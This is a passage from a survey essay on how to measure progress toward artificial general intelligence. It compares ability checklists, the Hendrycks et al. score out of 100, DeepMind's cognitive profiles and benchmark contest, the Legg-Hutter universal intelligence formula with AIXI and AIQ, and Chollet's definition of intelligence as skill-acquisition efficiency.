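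Seven scenarios, roughly in order of child development, meet most of these conditions. They include a preschool for robots or virtual agents, the grade-school reading curriculum, general video-game learning and the coffee test. In the high-school scenario, a virtual student attends a real class but receives the lessons as symbols, so it doesn't need to see or hear. Each task tests one or more of 14 areas of ability, such as memory, planning, emotion and building things. In one preschool task, Ben moves a ball from the red box to the blue box while Sam is out of the room, and the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is.

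Adams and colleagues suggested that a system's success on tasks covering 25 percent of the areas, in several scenarios, would be reasonable grounds for claiming interesting progress toward AGI. At 50 percent the progress would be very substantial, and at 90 percent the system would almost have reached AGI. They called this a qualitative assessment and saw no obvious way to derive a precise measure from it.

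This seems to contradict an essay Goertzel published with Wigmore less than a year earlier, in which a system with six of its ten components can perhaps do hardly anything. The two are technically compatible, because the roadmap counts abilities and the essay counts components. But if the essay is right, an AGI with half its components would do well in almost none of the 14 areas. A system that did well in seven would be either a nearly finished AGI or a collection of specialised programs, and "50 percent" would be badly wrong in both cases.

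The roadmap also quotes a warning from Laird and Wray that a design that meets some of the requirements for general intelligence may not be extendable to the others without losing the first ones. Their warning supports the essay. Adams and colleagues left this problem to individual research groups, but it also affects the measure, because a team at 50 percent might have to abandon its design to reach 60 percent.

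### The big switch

The obvious way to game a long list of tasks is to build a big switch, a collection of specialised programs with a selector that sends each task to the right one. Adams and colleagues raised this objection themselves. They didn't rule out that human intelligence works somewhat like this, but they did not want to encourage the approach. Their main reply was that many of the 14 areas involve learning and generalisation, so even a big switch for these areas would be selecting among programs that could themselves learn a great deal.

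This reply works only for the areas that involve learning. A fixed program can count objects without learning, and it gets the same credit as a general system. The test that the roadmap recommends is a better defence. It consists of a few dozen related tasks in an environment from a fairly broad class, such as an arbitrary preschool instead of one chosen in advance, so the builders of a big switch would not know exactly which programs to write.

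Tasks that combine abilities also make it harder to build a big switch that hands each task to a specialised program. Fourteen such programs could cover the list if each task tests one of the 14 areas, but if each task requires three areas, there are 364 possible combinations. The builders could avoid writing 364 programs by getting the original 14 to work together, but Goertzel and Wigmore consider making components work together to be what is hard about general intelligence.

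When a task combines several abilities, it is hard to tell which one is missing, as Tom Michael noted of neuropsychology. In their framework for Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues ask for tasks that isolate single abilities, though they include two abilities that draw on several others. Single-ability tasks are the easiest to cover with a "big switch", a collection of separate programs with one selected for each task. Burnell and colleagues also judge a system by what it accomplishes, regardless of how it works, so a big switch that passed everything would get full marks. That may be reasonable, because a collection of programs that handled every hidden task as well as people do would be hard to distinguish from an AGI in practice. The main worry is collections that cover half the list of abilities and can't be extended.

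### A score out of 100

The 2012 roadmap did not score any actual systems, but *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored two. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it leaves out physical skills. Its ten abilities, worth 10 points each, come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived largely through factor analysis. This statistical method finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well.

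| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a dropped glass bottle | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of invented words in order | 2 | 4 |
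| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Think of many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but do not tie the score to a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, but two careful graders could well reach different totals.

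### Profiles in place of a total

Burnell and colleagues object that earlier attempts, including this one, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Eight of the ten abilities they list are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic ones at once.

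In the proposed evaluation, examiners first give the system a wide range of tasks for each ability. The tasks should ideally be hidden from the system's developers and audited by a third party. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education then does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the examiners work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms on each ability. The result is a profile of ten percentages, which are not combined into a total.

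Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the human median on all ten abilities can match at least half of the sample. This is true for each ability separately, but the system may outperform far fewer people on all ten. If people's abilities were unrelated, a system exactly at the median on each would outperform only one person in 1,024 on everything. The proportion would be higher in practice because people who are good at one ability tend to be good at others. At least half of the people in the sample fall at or below the median on any one ability, so most would probably fail a standard that required them to be above the median on all ten.

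The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems because many of the necessary tests did not exist. Google DeepMind held a contest on Kaggle from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to get some of them built. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five abilities with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

The results came out on 1 June, according to nocode.tech's opinion piece *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The piece also repeats complaints from online commenters that AI had written another winning entry. Even if the complaints are right, they don't show that the test in that entry is bad.

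The prize-winning Turn Bench, from the executive functions track, is better documented. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, an account by one of its two creators, describes simple games whose conditions change partway through. In one set, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time, called this a critical mistake, and then kept building because "I must finish what I started". Five people tried the games and found them quite trivial. The contrast is striking, but five people fall far short of the large representative sample the framework requires.

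Another entry on the same track, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), tested planning by having models schedule employees' shifts. Scores ran from 0 to 100, measured against the best possible schedule. The average across all models fell from 81.5 on small problems to 28.6 on large ones, which had up to 3,360 slots to fill. Most people would probably do badly at that size too, so a low score here doesn't mean the same thing as a low score on Turn Bench, even though both tests are meant to measure executive functions. On the metacognition track, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on *Prajna-Bench* (2026), with 0.58 out of 1. Scores like these show where particular models struggled in early 2026, but not how many people the models would outperform.

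### Who sets the weights

Goertzel objected in 2011 that someone has to decide how much each kind of task counts. Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight their ten abilities equally to prioritise breadth, and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. The total depends heavily on this choice. If memory storage counted for 30 percent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together counted for half, it would score 68.

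GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, so it would still beat GPT-4 under either set of weights, by 44 to 21 or by 68 to 36. The claim that GPT-5 was an improvement is therefore much more secure than the claim that it was 57 percent of the way to AGI.

Comparisons between different developers' models are less reliable. In the shift-scheduling test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 85.4 on medium problems and 31.2 on large ones, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.6 and 47.6. With small, medium and large problems weighted equally, GPT-5.4 leads by 71.4 to 63.1. If the large problems counted for 60 percent and the others for 20 percent each, Opus would lead by 57 to 55. Goertzel's problem therefore arises even within a single ability. DeepMind's profiles do not require weighting the ten abilities against one another, but examiners still have to combine many tasks into one score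 for each ability. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a statistical model of how hard each task is might work better than a simple average. This would help with differences in difficulty, but someone would still have to choose the tasks.

With equal weights, the score also depends on how the designers divide up the list of abilities. Speed makes up a tenth of the 2025 score, as much as all of on-the-spot reasoning. Moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, which is part of speed, is worth one point, the same as planning, which is part of reasoning. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten abilities because it depends partly on hardware and networks, though they recommend measuring it separately. They count social cognition as a whole ability, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread it over several others. The 2012 roadmap has areas for emotion and motivation, which neither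 of the newer lists treats as a main ability. The three lists differ even though they all draw on research into human psychology, so that research does not settle how to divide intelligence into parts.

Adams and colleagues had seen a version of this problem. They refused to put the 14 areas in order, because robotics researchers tend to start with perception and movement, while researchers on logic-based projects tend to start with language and inference. They also doubted that a competition could cover the whole roadmap, since its organisers would have to set priorities, which would favour some approaches. Because of this neutrality, the roadmap could not produce a ranking.

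### What an average hides

In an average, a high score on one ability can make up for a zero on another. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90 percent overall but zero on long-term memory storage. They compare it to a person with amnesia.

Suppose system A scores 100 percent on nine abilities and zero on memory storage, while system B scores 60 percent on all ten. A has the higher average, 90 percent to 60. Suppose also that both systems spend a month learning the bookkeeping at a small firm, and that each does only as well as its weakest ability allows. A scores zero because it forgets every lesson overnight, while B scores 60 percent. A funder who looked only at the averages would back A, even though it cannot learn the job.

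The average is also a poor guide for developers. Adding complete memory storage to A would raise its average by ten points. Improving B from 60 to 80 percent on five abilities would also raise its average by ten points, but B would do no better at bookkeeping, because its other five abilities would still be at 60.

One possible remedy is a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero then makes the total zero, so B would score higher than A. But if A had 1 percent on memory storage, its geometric mean would jump to 63 percent, and it would outscore B even though it still forgot almost everything. Using the lowest of the ten scores would avoid this jump, but it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero and hide all the progress between them. Choosing between these rules requires knowing how much each ability depends on the others, which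 is a large part of the missing theory of how general intelligence develops.

Hendrycks and colleagues liken a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, but their score adds the parts up, so they recommend reporting the ten scores alongside the total. I think that's right, and the separate scores also matter for forecasts. A straight line through the totals for 2023 and 2025 would reach 100 around 2028 or 2029, but memory storage stayed at zero, so that forecast depends on progress in an ability that had not improved.

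A profile shows a gap in a system's abilities but not how much that gap matters. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten abilities will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They add that researchers still need to establish how each ability relates to practical performance. If Goertzel and Wigmore are right about synergy, one missing ability could weaken most of the others, and several low scores in a profile would then have a single cause. Otherwise, a system might be able to work around the gap.

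### Whether tests made for people work on machines

Goertzel's doubt about giving machines tests validated only on people also applies to the lists of abilities. Factor analysis shows which abilities vary together in people, but a system with a different design and history may have different strengths and weaknesses. Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition will probably not be relevant to AI systems, and that these systems will probably have abilities people lack.

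The same memory test can measure different abilities in people and language models. A person who remembers yesterday's conversation has stored it in long-term memory. A language model might pass the same test because its context window, the text it can take into account at once, still contains the conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long context windows are inefficient and will not scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. A test with a one-day delay could therefore credit a model with an ability that would fail in a month-long job. Testing over longer periods would address this, but it is slow and expensive.

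A related difficulty comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do. Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and people will use the system with its tools. They accept that the same model can seem more intelligent in a better harness, much as a person can with a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can look up historical events on the internet, a history quiz tests its searching more than its memory. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the test still measures something different from what it did without them.

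Test designers also can't assume that a system that answers hard questions will answer easy ones. Examiners often skip the easiest items with an able adult, who would almost certainly get them right. In November 2026, Google DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). It checks whether leading models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Examiners building a profile would therefore need to include even tasks that look too easy, and repeat them.

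The co-creator of Turn Bench doubts that such tests measure "cognitive abilities" in models at all, since it is debatable whether models have minds. The test could still be useful if its scores predicted how well models plan in real work, even if the ability behind those scores differed from the human one. But *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* acknowledges that Turn Bench does not closely match a real use and that its results are not known to be stable when the prompts are reworded. Researchers could test stability by rewording the games, and predictive value by comparing many models' scores with their performance on long projects.

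## The view that any agent can be scored by a formula that counts computation

Measuring progress with a list of human abilities requires choosing the abilities, deciding how much each one counts, and using tests that psychologists validated only on people. Some computer scientists have tried to avoid these choices by deriving a measure from the theory of computation. Their measure would apply to any agent, meaning anything that takes actions and receives information in return. A chess program, a rat and a person would all get scores on the same scale.

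Legg and Hutter made the best-known proposal in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, concluded that most of them amount to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this idea into a formula. The formula does not account for how much computation the agent uses, and several later researchers tried to correct this.

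### The formula, symbol by symbol

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. After each action it returns an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1.
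- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment on a chosen computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.

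For example, an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that collects a reward of 0.5 there adds about 0.0005 to its score. At 20 bits, the weight is about one in a million. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score is always between 0 and 1.

K measures how much structure there is to describe, which can differ greatly from size. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A random string of the same length almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than itself.

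The weights have to be unequal because E is infinite, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to 1. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. They point out that ordinary intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A polynomial can also fit all four numbers and continue with 58, but an examiner would mark that answer wrong.

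### A scale without a pass mark

Legg and Hutter worked out how the formula would rank some simple agents. Deep Blue would score very low, because it can do nothing except play chess, and the formula gives chess little weight since it takes a fairly long program to describe. It would score lower than a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, usually picks the best one, and tries a random action 10 percent of the time.

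A slightly better learner remembers its last two steps, so it can discover that alternating between "up" and "down" earns a reward. An even better learner looks two rewards ahead. In a playground environment, it gives up the small reward for resting at the bottom of a slide, because climbing leads to a larger reward on the way down. Each improvement should raise the score, whereas all of these agents would fail Turing's test.

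This ranking is a problem for Goertzel and Wigmore's claim that, for any test, some narrow program beats a partly general system. Here the weak general learner scores higher than the narrow program, as long as no single task has much of the weight.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

Finding the shortest program for an environment would require running every shorter program to see what it produces. Some programs never stop, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify them all in advance. A program that has run for a year might produce the environment in the next minute, or never. K is therefore uncomputable, and so is the score, because it depends on K.

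Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, has the highest possible score. Before each action, it considers every computable environment that fits what has happened so far, giving simpler ones more weight. It works through every possible future in each environment, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. The weighting requires K, so AIXI is uncomputable too. Knowing K would not help much in practice because of the combinatorial explosion of possible futures.

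Hutter's time-bounded version, AIXItl, is computable but too slow to use. It considers only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per action. There are about 2^l such programs, so each action takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. AIXItl must also complete a long search for proofs before its first action. Suppose l is 100, about the length in bits of twelve typed characters, and t is 1,000. A computer running 10^20 steps per second would then need about 400,000 years per action.

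### Whether the agent's computation should count

Legg and Hutter considered adding a limit on resources to their definition and decided that it would be "either superfluous, or wrong". If every real machine has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They also note that people don't usually judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, people wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

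The rat example is a persuasive argument about what intelligence is, but it is less helpful for measuring progress, because without a resource limit a huge table of memorised actions can get an excellent score. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that an agent can get arbitrarily close to the top score by storing what AIXI would do for the first k steps and ignoring everything after that. With two possible responses per step and k = 100, the table would need about 10^30 entries. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table would count as intelligent, since they care only about how well an agent performs. But a team with a half-built system needs to know what the system can achieve on existing hardware.

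Goertzel proposed two versions of an intelligence measure in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010), a year before the essay with Wigmore. The first averages an agent's performance over goals and environments, weighted by how likely or important they are for that kind of system. The second, "efficient pragmatic general intelligence", also divides performance by the computation used to achieve each goal. Goertzel added a measure of how general a system is, meant to separate general AI from narrow AI rigorously.

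Dividing reward by computation can rank a random agent above a careful planner. Suppose the planner earns a reward of 0.8 using 1,000 units of computation, and the random agent earns 0.1 using one unit. The planner scores 0.0008 per unit and the random agent scores 0.1, which is 125 times as much. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, considered this a serious flaw because "hyperactive" agents that act extremely fast and randomly could exploit it.

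They proposed giving every agent the same time budget instead. The agent spends part of its budget learning a game, and rewards from this phase don't count. It chooses when to switch irreversibly to an evaluation phase, where its score is the average reward over the games it completes. An agent that never switches gets zero. Averaging removes the advantage of playing many games quickly and badly. The learning phase also lets very different designs compete on the same scale, such as a program that plays thousands of practice games and one that skips practice and spends its whole budget reasoning.

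A fixed budget makes scores comparable only at that budget, so someone still has to choose it. A slow but capable system could rank last on a one-minute budget and first on a one-day budget.

### Making the difficulty computable

The environments use computation too, and a practical test cannot include ones that take a century to respond. A common solution is to replace K with a measure based on the work of the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds a penalty for running time:

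complexity = program length + log2(running time)

A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps therefore has a complexity of 30, the same as a 30-bit program that finishes in one step. Unlike K, this measure is computable, because once a search has found one program that works, it can abandon any other that has already run too long to beat it.

José Hernández-Orallo had used Levin's measure in 1998 for the C-test, a set of letter sequences like those in IQ tests. In one question that Legg and Hutter reproduce, the sequence is "a, d, g, j", the answer is m, and the complexity is 9. Harder sequences have complexities of up to 14. People's results were intuitively reasonable, but the test covers only prediction, so an agent never has to act, explore or plan.

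Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, extended the idea to interactive environments. They wanted an "anytime test" for any person, animal or machine, however slow or fast, that examiners could stop at any moment and still get an approximate score. The test accounts for the time used and adapts to the subject, so a strong agent moves on to complex environments instead of spending hours on trivial ones. It also gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's formula does.

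This last change answers an objection in Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008). Occam's razor is a reason to prefer short answers, but the programs in the formula are questions, and longer programs are generally harder questions. Hibbard suggested that the harder questions should count for more. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, two strong agents that have both mastered the simple environments can differ only in environments that hardly affect their scores. Their scores are therefore nearly equal, which makes the formula a poor measure of progress near human level.

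### AIQ, a version that runs

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a working test called AIQ (Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient). They avoided calculating Kolmogorov complexity, K, by generating random programs in BF, a programming language with eight commands, and using each program as an environment. Short programs turn up more often by chance, so simple environments automatically get more weight, and the score is the average reward over the sample. Each environment may take at most 1,000 computing steps per cycle, and about 90 percent of the programs stay within this limit. A random bit determines whether gains and losses are swapped, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

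Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent. With 100,000 cycles in each environment, they finished in the order that the researchers expected.

| Place | Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and simulates possible futures |
| 2 | HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| 3 | Q(λ) | Works like Q(0), but also gives earlier actions credit for a reward |
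| 4 | Q(0) | Learns the long-term value of each action in each situation |
| 5 | Freq | Usually repeats the action with the best average reward, ignoring its observations |
| 6 | Random | Acts at random, and scores zero |

With fewer cycles, all the learners scored lower, but only MC-AIXI changed rank, because its complex model takes a long time to learn. Legg and Veness tried and failed to modify it to do as well on short runs. Goertzel and Wigmore's argument implies a similar pattern in unfinished systems, where the most powerful design loses to simpler ones until enough of it is in place. MC-AIXI, though, had all its components from the start but lacked experience.

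AIQ limits how much computation the environments use, but not how much the agents use. When Legg and Veness let MC-AIXI simulate more futures before each action, its score rose consistently. MC-AIXI therefore came first partly because it used much more computation than its rivals, and one cannot tell from the score alone how much of its lead came from better design.

The experiment provides limited evidence about progress toward AGI. All six agents are extremely simple by the standards of 2026, and nearly 40 percent of the environments came from programs of ten symbols or fewer. The experiment shows that the formula can rank basic learning programs sensibly. It included no people, so it does not show where human-level intelligence would fall on the scale.

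### People and a simple program take the same test

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) did include people in *Comparing humans and AI agents*. They gave a simplified version of the anytime test, without the adaptive difficulty or the timing, to 20 students and staff from a university department and to Q-learning, the standard algorithm behind Q(0) in the AIQ experiment.

The test has seven environments, each with between three and nine connected cells. The subject moves from cell to cell, as do two characters called Good and Evil, which follow repeating patterns. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves negative ones. The subject has to work out which is which, then learn the pattern well enough to follow Good and avoid Evil. The smallest environment lasts 20 steps and the largest 80, and all seven together last 350. People saw coloured squares and neutral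 symbols, so the screen did not show which character was Evil.

Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and random behaviour would average zero. Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did worse in environments with more complex patterns, though the correlation was weaker for people (−0.26) than for Q-learning (−0.44).

With only 20 people, the test could have missed a modest difference. The published statistics are compatible with anything from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09, so they rule out a large human lead on this test. But a good measure of general intelligence should have put people far ahead, because Q-learning cannot hold a conversation, read a sentence or make coffee.

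Some details favoured the program. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues chose its two main settings by trying 400 combinations, each in 1,000 practice sessions. People had no such preparation, and they could not wipe their memories between environments as the program did. But the researchers did not think these details explained the result. They also doubted that longer sessions would help people, since people found some complex patterns very difficult and Q-learning improves with more steps.

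They concluded that the test was not general enough and that the choice of environments was probably the reason. Favouring short programs produces environments with many simple patterns and almost no rich interaction. It leaves out social situations and tasks where knowledge builds up over time, which is where people have the greatest advantage. Legg and Veness similarly explained that algorithms are well suited to environments with simple random patterns.

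Defenders of the formula could instead accept the result. Legg and Hutter wondered in 2007 whether people might have little more universal intelligence than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing human senses. This position is consistent, but it makes the measure useless for tracking progress toward AGI. If a simple algorithm from the 1980s already matches people, a human-level score is no evidence that a system is close to AGI.

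### Different weights, different winners

The formula's weights depend on which reference machine someone chooses, even though the formula was supposed to remove the need to choose weights. Each environment is weighted by the length of its shortest program, and that length depends on the machine that runs it. On a computer with a built-in command for drawing mazes, for example, mazes have short programs and therefore large weights.

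Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. Agent A scores 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, while agent B scores 0.3 and 0.8. On one machine, the shortest program is one bit long for the maze and two bits long for the card game, so the weights are 1/2 and 1/4:

- A: 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.475
- B: 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.35

On another machine the lengths are the other way round, and the weights swap:

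- A: 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.275
- B: 0.3 × 1/4 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.475

Neither agent has changed, but B now wins. A difference of one bit in each program was enough.

A well-known theorem limits the change in K from switching machines to a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. An extra 100 bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a trillion-digit string. But the weights are powers of two, so a 100-bit change can multiply or divide a weight by 2^100.

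Hibbard proved in 2008 that, for any chosen environment, there is a reference machine that gives it half of the maximum total weight and gives all the others combined as little as one likes. Suppose chess has a weight of 0.5 and all other environments together have at most 0.001. If Deep Blue collects a reward of 0.9 at chess, it scores at least 0.45. A general agent that collects 0.5 at chess and does perfectly everywhere else scores at most 0.251.

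Equal weights would not solve the problem. Hibbard considered a finite number of environments, none of which ever returns to an earlier state, and gave equal weight to all environments of the same size. Every agent then gets the same score, because across all these environments the past provides no information about the future, so learning does not help. A useful measure has to favour environments where the past is informative, and someone has to decide which environments to favour.

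Leike and Hutter extended these negative results in 2015, although Hutter himself had invented AIXI and co-written the formula. One of their constructions uses an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if an agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and 1 forever otherwise. It also uses a machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999. AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, then scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. No agent can score in between, so the continuous scale becomes a pass-or-fail test of the first action.

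They also proved that for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, some machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes. They concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

AIXI can also behave badly if its own reference machine is a poor choice. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" version that starts out nearly certain that departing from a fixed routine will bring zero reward forever. As long as the routine yields reasonably high reward, this AIXI follows it and never learns that the danger is imaginary. If the routine predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, it does worse than random guessing. A system that only predicts can recover from a bad start because it sees the right answer whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes.

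No weighting of the ten human abilities could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, but under the universal measure, even a claim that a new version of a system is better than the old one depends on how environments are weighted. Leike and Hutter proved that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment rewards one and punishes the other at the point where they differ.

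### How defenders reply

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change the ranking. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine is simple. They also suggested letting agents practise on sample environments before the test. According to Legg and Veness, AIXI would then score highly on any reference machine, since it could learn which kinds of environment to expect. But they accept that the choice of machine still matters for more limited agents, which include every system that anyone will build.

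Their second, empirical defence is that BF, the first and only reference machine Legg and Veness tried, ranked the agents sensibly. The results stayed qualitatively the same when they changed the number of symbols or swapped the order of observations and rewards. If sensible rankings required a carefully chosen machine, their first attempt would probably have failed, so this is decent evidence that bad machines are unusual. But the changes were minor, and the agents differed so much in sophistication that many reasonable tests would have put them in the same order. Two strong systems with different strengths, like A and B above, would be a much harder case.

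A third reply is that the troublesome machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One attempt to assign each machine a stable probability, based on how easily the machines imitate one another, ended in a proof that no such probabilities exist. Another idea is to allow only machines that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, and vice versa, but someone has to choose the standard machine. The rule might also fail to exclude dogmatic machines. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a machine that makes AIXI follow a routine unless its expected reward falls below 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to imitate the standard one. The standard machine can also imitate that machine with a short program if the routine is simple.

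Legg and Veness mention a more promising option: using a complex machine that resembles the real world, so that likely challenges get large weights. This would make the scores more useful, because people want systems that work on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, which starts without knowledge of roads, even though Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Weights based on the real world would rightly favour Google's system on the road. But someone would have to decide how much driving matters compared with nursing or mathematics. Goertzel's 2010 definition leaves room for this decision.

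### Work since 2025

Recent papers have kept the idea of averaging over many environments but mostly given up the claim that one set of weights is correct. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Simplicity may be a sensible guide when choosing between explanations, but that does not mean performance in simple environments matters more.

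*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) measures generality as an agent's average performance over a stated distribution of tasks, with a stated resource budget. On this view, "this system is general" is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks, their weights and the resources allowed. The paper also defines a stricter score, the highest level that the agent reaches on at least a chosen share of tasks. If an agent scores 1 on 80 percent of tasks and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.8, but its stricter score is 0 when the chosen share is 90 percent.

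Testing systems on fixed tasks with a fixed computing budget gives up on a universal scale, but it is much more practical for tracking partial progress. A developer can use the same test to compare this year's system with last year's. The result doesn't measure performance on other tasks or with other budgets, so a funder who cares about different tasks needs a different test.

*CPR-IE* (September 2026) revives the attempt to combine performance and resource use in a single number. Its score multiplies measures of compression, prediction and resource use, each raised to a power that determines how much it counts. The paper also includes a method for making decisions when the powers are uncertain.

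A simplified example shows how the weight given to computation can change which system scores higher. Suppose the score is performance divided by computation raised to a power a. System X achieves 80 with 100 units of computation, and system Y achieves 40 with 10 units. If a is 0.1, X wins by about 50 to 32. If a is 0.5, Y wins by about 12.6 to 8. The two systems tie at a ≈ 0.3. The theory of computation does not determine which side of that value is right, because the answer depends on what computation costs the user and how much the user would gain from better performance.

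## The view that a test should measure how efficiently unfamiliar tasks are learned

Besides computation, a test can take into account how much experience and built-in knowledge a system needs to become good at something. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that tests should do this. Suppose one program masters a new board game after ten practice games and another needs ten million. They might draw every match, but on Chollet's view the first is far more intelligent.

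Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that developers can give a system almost any level of skill at a task, either with training data or by programming in what they know. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability that would also have worked on other subjects. Deep Blue played well without this ability because its programmers built in what they had learned about chess. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence in a machine, unless the task is to learn many new tasks.

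### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. In simplified form, the intelligence that a system shows on one task is

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

- Skill is the level of performance that the system reaches after training.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
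- Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing when one combines the system's starting knowledge with the simplest rule that would have worked perfectly in training.

The full formula averages this over the different ways training could go, and then over tasks, with more weight on the more valuable ones.

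Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of the four. In one of Chollet's examples, a program learns that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". The simplest rule that fits both examples labels every positive number "true" and every other number "false". This rule fails on the next number, −0.1, which is also labelled "true". A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right. The shortest rule that fits past examples may therefore not be enough to handle new cases.

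Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for each. System A has priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.1, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 2. System B has priors of 0.3 and experience of 0.5, so it scores 0.5. An ordinary benchmark would rate them equally. For a program with the entire solution built in, the task has a generalisation difficulty of zero, so the program scores zero however well it performs.

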